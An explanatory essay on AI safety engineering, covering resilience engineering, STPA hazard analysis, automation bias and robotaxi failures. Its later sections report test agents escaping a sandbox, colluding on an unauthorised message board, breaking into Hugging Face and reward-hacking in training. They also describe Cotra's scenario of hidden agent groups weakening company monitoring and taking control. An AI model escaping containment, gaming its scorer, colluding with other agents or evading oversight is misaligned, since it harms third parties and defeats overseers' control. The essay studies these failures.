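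### Safety-I, Safety-II and Safety-III

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods are leading figures in resilience engineering, the study of how organisations cope with events nobody planned for. Safety-I is Hollnagel's name for what he sees as the usual approach, in which engineers look for what goes wrong, trace the causes and treat people mainly as a source of error. He proposes Safety-II, in which engineers study how everyday work goes right and try to make that happen more often.

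The best argument that safety comes from people adapting is that no design covers everything. Surfing Complexity, a blog by the software engineer Lorin Hochstein, explains that people fill the gaps by adjusting how they work. These adjustments usually make the system safer, but investigators tend to notice only the ones that contributed to an accident.

Suppose a strike holds the shop's parcels at the local depot for five weeks, but the courier's computer marks them as delivered when they reach the depot. By the time customers open their parcels, the 30 days for returns have passed. An agent that followed the policy exactly would refuse them all. An experienced clerk would probably work out the problem after a few complaints and start counting from the day each parcel really arrived. The records would then show ordinary refunds, so managers might never learn that the policy had failed.

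In 2022 slides for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, Woods writes that a system can be both reliable and brittle. A refund agent that decides 99.9 per cent of ordinary requests correctly might still fail completely during the strike.

Nancy Leveson thinks this misdescribes her profession. She uses the name Safety-III for her own approach, which extends methods that aerospace and defence engineers have used for about 70 years. Leveson, in *Safety-III*, compares the three:

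| | Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it | Safety-II | Safety-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | As few things as possible go wrong | As many things as possible go right | No losses that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable |
| Cause of accidents | Failures and malfunctions | The same everyday processes that produce success | Poor control of hazards |
| People | A liability | A source of flexibility | Able to be flexible because the design allows it |
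| Variation in how people work | Harmful | Inevitable and useful | Usually there for good reasons, so the design should keep it from causing harm |

In an earlier paper, *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-I a straw man. She writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed designers could foresee and prevent everything, and that people in most industries do not wait for accidents before they act. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments before anyone catches an infection.

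She also finds "going right" too vague to guide an engineer. It is good if passengers enjoy a flight, but that has nothing to do with whether the plane crashes. A long run without accidents can even mislead people by making them more confident when the risk has not changed. A year without a large fraud is a poor reason to remove the cap on the refund agent's payments.

Leveson mainly objects that when safety depends on someone improvising, the designers have left a hazard uncontrolled. If a nurse connects a feeding tube to the wrong line, a careful colleague may notice in time, but connectors that do not fit each other would prevent the mistake. She would therefore eliminate a hazard where possible, otherwise make it rarer, and only then try to limit the harm. She still thinks it is usually safest to combine prevention with a way to recover. The shop could eliminate one hazard by sending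 refunds only to the card that paid for the order.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Leveson wants people to be able to handle the unexpected, but says this ability has to come from the whole system, not just its operators. She notes, with some irritation, that Hollnagel ends by recommending the traditional methods alongside his own. A commenter on Hochstein's 2020 post tries to reconcile the two sides, arguing that relying on human adaptation is both dangerous and inevitable, so engineers should reduce the danger through design and build up people's expertise to handle the rest.

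Another comment identifies a real disagreement. It quotes Leveson as writing that engineers know the design of an engineered system and can usually predict the behaviour that emerges when its parts interact. Resilience engineers doubt this, and their doubts are stronger for AI because nobody can work out from a trained model's design how it will behave.

But AI also weakens the case for relying on adaptation, because it often replaces the people who used to adapt. If the shop replaces 50 clerks with an agent and five supervisors, far fewer people will be reading customers' messages when the strike begins. Adaptation can also create dangers. In 2020 hackers reportedly broke into Twitter with login details they had found in the company's internal chat. Hochstein suspects that employees had shared them there as a workaround, as people do when the proper method is slow or broken.

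### Searching the whole system for hazards

Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system interact. A laboratory can test a blood sample correctly, and a doctor can respond sensibly to the result she sees. But if the result was garbled on the way, the patient may still be harmed, and making each part more reliable would not prevent this.

Her method for finding such problems is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages:

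1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Turn each hazard round to get a constraint. "The desk pays the wrong person" becomes "the desk must not pay the wrong person".
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback they receive. At the refund desk, managers set the policy, staff can pause the agent, the agent proposes refunds, and a payment program sends the money.
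3. Ask of each command how it could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, harmful when given, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or kept up for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and add requirements to prevent it.

The third stage might produce these results for the refund agent, if the shop also lets it freeze suspicious accounts:

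| How the action is unsafe | Example | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent does not propose a refund that the shop owes | Customers can appeal to a person, and staff recheck a sample of refusals |
| Harmful when given | It proposes a refund to a stranger's account | Money goes only to the card that paid |
| Wrong time or order | It proposes a second refund while the bank is still processing the first | The payment program blocks a second refund until the bank has answered |
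| Wrong duration | It keeps an honest customer's account frozen after the fraud check has ended | A freeze ends after 48 hours unless a person renews it |

The same questions apply to the staff. They might pause the agent too late, and in the fourth stage analysts look for possible reasons. Perhaps the staff's screen counts every closed case as a success, or the supervisor on duty needs a manager's permission, or it is the busiest day of the year and nobody wants to stop sales. None of these explanations involves a fault in the model, but each suggests a requirement, such as letting the supervisor pause the agent without asking anyone.

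Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for an agent that helps with research inside an AI company, where the staff do not know whether they can trust it. He found dangers that the argument had not made explicit. For example, staff might delay a shutdown because of pressure to finish important work, the agent might talk a human reviewer into approving something harmful, or a reset command might fail without anyone checking. The original argument was only a sketch, so a systematic search would be expected to add to it, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these problems.

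The method takes time, though perhaps less than its reputation suggests. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time on the analysis for five months. Finding the same defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He also thinks language models could do some of the work, because STPA divides it into small, well-defined questions.

According to Surfing Complexity, Leveson told a workshop that hazard analysis can find problems but can never prove that none are left. The resilience engineers agree with her on this point.

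### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make an argument about AI similar to Leveson's. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write such ordinary messages, so the better defence is to scan emails and block dangerous pages.

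The refund agent has the same difficulty when a customer writes that a parcel never came. An honest claim and a false one can use identical words, so no amount of training on the words would let the agent tell them apart, though checking the courier's record might.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say their argument is weaker for accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) extends their argument. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) It argues that good benchmark scores are necessary but cannot establish safety, because accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification. For example, one American health system chose patients for extra care with a model that used past spending as a measure of how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and predicting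 spending more accurately would not have helped.

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a short reply, objects to ruling out safety measures either in the model or in the system around it. Some measures work best in the model and others in the system, and engineers have to decide case by case.

Recent results support this reply, because models differ in what they are disposed to do when they have the chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a cybersecurity test of whether a model with a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also tested both models on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, with and without an automatic review of their actions:

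| Model | Unsafe outcomes without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Replacing the model cut unsafe outcomes by 89 per cent, and adding the review to the old model cut them by 80 per cent. The review removed only a quarter of the new model's unsafe outcomes, perhaps because those that remained were also hard for the reviewer to recognise. A developer ran these tests on its own product, and models sometimes behave better when a task looks like a test. The results still show that the same safeguard can leave very different risks with different models, so the shop needs to know how its agent tends to behave as well as the surroundings it works in.

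### People as the fallback

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor backups for machines. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator has to take over when something goes wrong, after long periods without practice. Until then the job is to watch, and even a motivated person can pay close attention for only about half an hour when little happens on the display.

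By this reasoning, a better agent can make its supervisors worse at catching mistakes. Suppose an employee checks 500 refunds a day. If the agent gets one in 100 wrong, she sees about five mistakes a day and stays alert to them. If the agent improves to one in 10,000, she sees about one mistake every 20 working days. The shop is much better off, but she is less likely to catch that mistake, so the shop may need to spend more on her training as the agent improves.

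Experiments have found that AI advice has large effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. For the main set of 40 X-rays, the researchers deliberately made 12 suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
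|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong in more than half of the cases where they received bad advice. The suggestions were wrong in almost a third of cases, far more often than a good system's would be, and reviewers who rarely see an error may be even less suspicious.

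A wider review, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is only slightly more encouraging. It pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Human review could still be a useful check on rare and serious errors, which average performance may hide, but a company cannot assume its reviewers add safety without measuring their effect.

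*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), a set of slides from a seminar in Norway, cites a study in which AI help was useful or harmful depending on how hard the problem was. Having the AI explain itself, a natural remedy, brought no improvement in that study.

Kroll and colleagues add that a weak human fallback can shift blame from the system to the person. After the Uber accident in Arizona described earlier, prosecutors charged the test car's safety driver with negligent homicide, although the software had also failed. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the responsibility for a failure of the whole system. A clerk who has ten seconds to approve each refund would be in a similar position.

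People are a better fallback when they have the power to act. Kroll and colleagues note that engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather but could not stop the launch. They conclude that an organisation has to agree in advance which concerns will be decisive, as well as allow people to raise them. The shop could decide, for example, that it will stop the agent after three confirmed payments to the wrong person in an hour, whatever the day's sales targets.

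### Stopping as the fallback

When people are too slow, a machine can put itself into a safe state, which for a car usually means stopping. Two cases from San Francisco show how much can depend on where and how the car stops.

In the October 2023 Cruise accident mentioned earlier, the robotaxi stopped after it hit the pedestrian. It then started to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over normally makes everyone safer by getting the car out of traffic, but it was the wrong choice here because she was under the car, which the software had not detected. Cruise recalled its 950 cars the following month and changed the software to keep them stationary after a collision like this. The fix dealt with one situation, but a car's software still has to detect what has happened before it can select a safe way to stop.

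The other case involved many cars rather than a mistake by one. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask the company's staff to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer blocked the streets.

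ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo told The Voice, a local news site, that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area, so some must have stalled more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold before they reached the company.

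Hundreds of stopped cars can keep an ambulance from reaching a patient, while a single one is a nuisance. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Leveson could say that Waymo's designers had failed to control the hazard of a fleet blocking emergency routes. A resilience engineer could reply that police officers and Waymo's own staff did adapt, but could not give the fleet enough help.

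The refund desk could have the same problem. Suppose the agent normally passes 300 unusual requests a day to staff who can handle 500. If the courier's strike raises the number to 3,000, the backlog grows by 2,500 a day. After three days, 7,500 customers are waiting, and the next one faces a 15-day wait. One event that makes every case unusual can therefore overwhelm a human fallback that has plenty of spare capacity on ordinary days.

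Waymo had introduced its confirmation requests when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the December failure, Waymo began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for emergency crews. The software change makes the cars less dependent on staff, but it also removes a human check on their decisions at the junction.

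Philip Koopman told Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should go further and require a company that mishandles a blackout to prove it can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and cut phone connections as well as power, and a fix for dark traffic lights would then help little.

Another surprise came in July 2026, when holiday traffic in San Francisco stood still for so long that waiting robotaxis ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Waiting was safe only while the batteries lasted. In November, Waymo recalled its cars partly because of trouble at junctions where a person was directing traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Police had directed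 traffic by hand during the power cut 11 months earlier.

The company also seems to have learned to act sooner. Waymo tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026, then paused the service late that morning. At least two cars still got stuck, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, but with fewer cars on the road, staff had fewer to rescue. This is close to Woods's recommendation to adapt before a system reaches the limit of what it can handle.

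### AI agents in a crisis

So far the AI has been the thing that fails while people try to recover. As companies give agents more authority, agents will also take part in the recovery, and Woods fears they will be poor partners. An agent acts on its own model of the situation, and may keep doing what would be right under that model after the situation has changed.

Woods's slides present evidence from aviation, a new analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 incidents and accidents in which automation affected how crews handled an abnormal situation. In some, automated systems counteracted the crew's attempts to recover. One system could also hide a problem in another by compensating for it, until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. Crews could be unsure which system had authority over what, and sometimes got control back late and abruptly. The cases show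 what designers should test for, but they cannot show how often automation helps, since they were chosen because something had gone wrong.

Something similar could happen at the refund desk if the courier's records went offline. One agent might fill in the missing delivery dates with estimates, and a second might treat the estimates as facts and refuse refunds. Staff would see a normal screen. If they cancelled the refusals, the second agent might issue them again. Woods recommends testing how well people and agents work together when something interrupts them, and showing people what each agent is about to do.

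Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, applies a similar concern to the teams that keep online services running. He is responding to Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea that AI agents should handle outages first and call a person only when a problem is new. Hochstein expects that some teams will do this and that it will work in many cases. But to repair anything, the agents will need permission to change live systems without human approval.

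Hochstein predicts that one day an outage will be too complicated for the agents. They will try a repair that makes things worse, then try again, instead of calling for help. When people step in, they will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, and may have to contend with agents that are still making changes. He thinks better models could make this harder, because their behaviour will become more complex without becoming more human.

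This is a prediction, and he cites no outage that has happened this way. Tane could reply that engineers can train agents to recognise when a problem is beyond their ability, or limit how many repairs they may attempt. A limit is easier to check than training. The shop could allow an agent one attempt at a repair before it has to call someone, and give staff a switch that withdraws every agent's permission to make changes but keeps the logs available. Staff should practise using the switch in a rehearsed outage, while the agents are still attempting repairs.

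## Does tolerance work if the AI gets around its limits or the first failure is final?

Tolerance can work against an AI that tries to get around its limits, but those limits have to be much stronger than the ones that contain ordinary mistakes. If the first failure is final, tolerance cannot work, because nobody is left to repair the damage. Engineers seldom have to think about either case, so the tolerance approach usually assumes, without stating it, that the failing part does not seek out weaknesses in its surroundings and that someone survives to learn from the failure. The first assumption is true of a worn pump. The second is true of a bridge collapse, after which other engineers study the wreckage and build the next bridge differently.

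### The attack on Hugging Face

The first assumption failed in July 2026. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, but left out some of the safeguards used in its products so it could measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

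Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. They were trying to pass the test, and many of them were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because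 they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They were wrong, so the attack did not improve their scores.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's own customers were unaffected. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) calls the immediate consequences limited but says the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

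OpenAI responded with changes to both the surroundings and the models:

| Security and monitoring | Training |
|---|---|
| Several independent barriers between test environments and other networks | Rewards for recognising a broken or impossible task, then asking for help or stopping |
| Automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of its most capable models when they train or take tests with tools | Practice in distrusting instructions from agents that have no authority to give them |
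| A rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Practice in keeping to the original task and permissions during long jobs |

The training had to change because it had helped cause the problem. In one earlier exercise, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and the training system rewarded it. Such attempts to get past limits became more common as training continued. The July attack was therefore unlike most of the erratic errors that Hägele and colleagues measured. It fits their warning that a badly chosen training objective could make an AI steadily pursue the wrong goal, although the agents also interfered with one another.

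### What a search does to a guard

Suppose the refund desk's $500 limit lets through two payments of $400 on the same order. An agent that sometimes misreads prices will find this gap only by accident. An agent rewarded in training for closing cases may try different actions until one closes a case, and then use the gap every time.

Littlewood and Rushby's bound, described earlier, shows how much protection this removes. It multiplies the chance that the complex part fails by the chance that the simple guard has any flaw. If the agent keeps trying, the first number is effectively 1, and only the second still protects anyone. Leaving aside problems common to both parts, the bounds are:

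| Guard | Chance that it has a flaw | Bound if the agent attempts harm on one request in 1,000 | Bound if the agent searches until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page of carefully reviewed code | 1% | 1 in 100,000 per request | 1 in 100 overall |
| A large software environment | Almost 100% | About 1 in 1,000 per request | Almost certain failure |

The real odds are better than the last column suggests, because an agent may run out of time before it finds a flaw. But a guard that stops 99.99 per cent of accidents may still be almost useless against an agent searching for its flaws. A guard with no flaws works equally well against both.

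Many agents are also more likely to find a flaw than one is. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding a flaw, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one will find it (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰), and that agent can then tell the others.

The agents also influenced one another's behaviour. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent wrote "GO". Some agents refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents using the shared message board during the main period of the attack quickly joined in. A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore misjudge how they will behave in a group.

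### Would better containment have been enough?

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls a sole focus on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months, and that if they have the same motivations, they will try their hardest to find whatever holes remain. She wants companies, researchers and governments to develop a science of training models that are not motivated to cheat, and to set minimum standards. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company tries to patch each escape route, but that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do.

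Many security specialists blame the company's precautions instead. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the attack a major operational failure. He writes that security engineers have dealt with escapes from test environments for over 30 years, so they assume that one will eventually happen and add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that researchers found the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. The danger was also foreseeable, since expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack (Barry, 2026, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*).

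OpenAI's own record of the weeks before the attack supports the specialists:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, and they decide that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have seriously compromised an internal service, and take it offline |
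| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it connects them to the attack |

OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software around its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during this test. These results are good evidence that July's attack was preventable, but weaker evidence that the next one will be, because OpenAI ran both checks after it knew what to look for.

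Cotra's prediction is about more capable agents, so she and the specialists could both be right. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that known methods would have prevented the July attack, but deny that anyone has solved the problem for later agents. They still expect extra investment in controlling agents to achieve more than extra investment in alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend).

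The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, goes further and says it is entirely wrong to build controls around predicting a model's behaviour. It argues that nobody can list everything a model might try, so companies should enforce a boundary from outside the model. But OpenAI's test environment was such a boundary, and its designers had not foreseen what the agents would try. If training makes a model less inclined to search for holes, an imperfect boundary will last longer. The later GPT-6 Astra gives some grounds for hope, since it never went beyond its permitted target in the cybersecurity test described earlier.

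Learning from the July attack also depended on AI. The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files to study in six days, so they relied on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. According to Axios, they do not believe this agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm that it didn't.

### When nobody can learn from the failure

Everyone involved in the July attack could study it and try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI may not allow a second attempt. Developers can test their safety methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but at some point they will have to rely on those methods for AI that is strong enough to do so. If the methods fail on the stronger AI, no one will survive to correct them.

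If the first failure is final, tolerance loses its main advantage, which is that people can practise recovery. A company can practise restoring a deleted database because it has a copy and a mistake in the exercise does no lasting harm, but nobody can practise recovering from human extinction. Even Wildavsky, who usually preferred resilience, made an exception for disasters from which people could not recover.

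Small risks of such a disaster add up if people take them repeatedly. If the risk in each year is p and does not change, then

chance of surviving n years = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Risk per year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% |

A 0.1 per cent yearly risk of ruin adds up to almost a one-in-ten chance within a century. Many people would accept that for a single business. If 1,000 shops each have a 0.1 per cent chance of going bankrupt in a year, about one will close and the other 999 can learn from its mistake, but there is only one humanity, so no others could learn from its first failure.

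The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, and the best reply is that it might fall. If it starts at 0.1% and drops by a tenth every year, the total risk over all future years is at most 1% (0.1% / 0.1). The dispute is then about whether people can learn enough from smaller failures to keep reducing the risk of one that is final.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting numbers on this risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, and experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk is below 0.1 per cent.

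But an unknown risk may still be large. Someone who thinks the three rows of the table are equally likely should put the chance of surviving a century at about 75 per cent, because the worst row lowers the average. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nothing justifies treating the rows as equally likely. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

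### Will there be a warning?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect smaller failures to come first. In a 2025 essay, they imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it. In 2026, they cited the July attack and similar incidents as support, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces.

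The attack also exposed a gap in Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. In their example, a paperclip robot does little damage when it fails a test, but OpenAI's agents caused harm while they were being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan now write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, doubts that the next warning will be as clear. These agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they could easily have hidden. She thinks that within six months leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. She finds it plausible that such a group could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain control as staff handed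 over more of their work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

This forecast has many steps, and people could interrupt the process at several of them. The July agents did not try to take over OpenAI. But the first steps would be hard to see, so a lack of warnings would not mean that nothing was happening. Tolerance depends heavily here on people detecting agents that are trying to stay hidden, and the delay of more than a week in July is discouraging.

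### Defences spread through society

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly advise against relying on any single barrier. Their case is strongest for misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm. A nonproliferation policy tries to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, they argue that such a policy is brittle because rivals can match the leading models within months, and one discovery that made training cheap could defeat it. A society that had relied on the policy would then have few other defences.

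They would rather put defences wherever an attack could do damage. People defended against early internet worms by improving browsers and operating systems, installing security updates faster, and paying people who reported flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. Similarly, someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so companies that screen orders for synthetic biology products can stop the attacker whether the instructions came from an AI or a library.

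Hugging Face's response to the July attack shows that a central safeguard can hinder local defenders. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that when the company's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

For accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on incentives. They argue that an unsafe product mainly harms the company that uses it and the place where it is used, so both have good reasons to be careful. They contrast Waymo's strong safety record and commercial success with Cruise and Uber, whose safety failures helped end their self-driving car programmes. They think the link between safety and commercial success is causal, and that the threat of losing a licence helped.

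The July attack doesn't fit this account well, because much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. Kapoor and Narayanan now want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. That would restore some of the incentive, but liability works only if someone sues and the company can pay, so it does little to discourage companies from risking extinction.

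Whether spreading defences helps also depends on how an attack could succeed. Suppose an attacker must get through five independent stages, each with an 80 per cent chance of stopping him. He succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵). If instead he needs to break into only one of 1,000 hospitals, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping him out, the chance that they all keep him out is only 37 per cent. The other hospitals can learn from the attack and recover if the harm stays in one hospital, but if a single success releases a deadly epidemic, having many defenders gives the attacker more chances to cause it.

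The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI and jobs but not their view of its risks. According to their May essay, he argues that AI is abnormal because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, and that this justifies extraordinary action by governments. They reply that such action tends to expand and would still not contain the technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, disputes their claim that people can stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) thinks the July attack is evidence against the hope that defenders' AI will hold off rogue agents.

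Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some measures that make society more resilient to ordinary AI, such as releasing powerful models for anyone to use, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

### If both assumptions fail

If an AI searches for weaknesses and needs to succeed only once, engineers cannot rely on a guard that works most of the time, and they cannot improve it after it fails. The predictability approach does not solve this problem either. The evidence that training has worked comes from tests, which models sometimes recognise as tests, and a mathematical proof holds only if its assumptions are true. A 1 per cent chance that those assumptions are wrong is ten times the yearly risk of 0.1 per cent in the table.

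The remaining option is not to run the system. OpenAI did this on a small scale after July, when it locked away the research model and stopped using it. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence about its safeguards and its models' behaviour. Deciding not to release a product is a different step and can come too late, because the model that did most of the damage was never on sale.

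Giving up a system has drawbacks that the survival table leaves out. An AI that nobody runs cannot find a cure or a software flaw, and some of those discoveries would have saved lives. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments need a strong justification for restricting people's freedom over a danger that reasonable people dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that people can end a delay that proves unnecessary but cannot undo extinction. That answer is persuasive if the danger is real and a delay would give people time to reduce it, but much less so if rivals build the same system anyway.

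One company's restraint may achieve little on its own. If ten companies each run an independent 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe a year, the combined risk is about 1 per cent, and it falls only to about 0.9 per cent if one stops. Cotra draws a similar conclusion in her Axios interview and calls for uniformly enforced rules that everyone agrees on.
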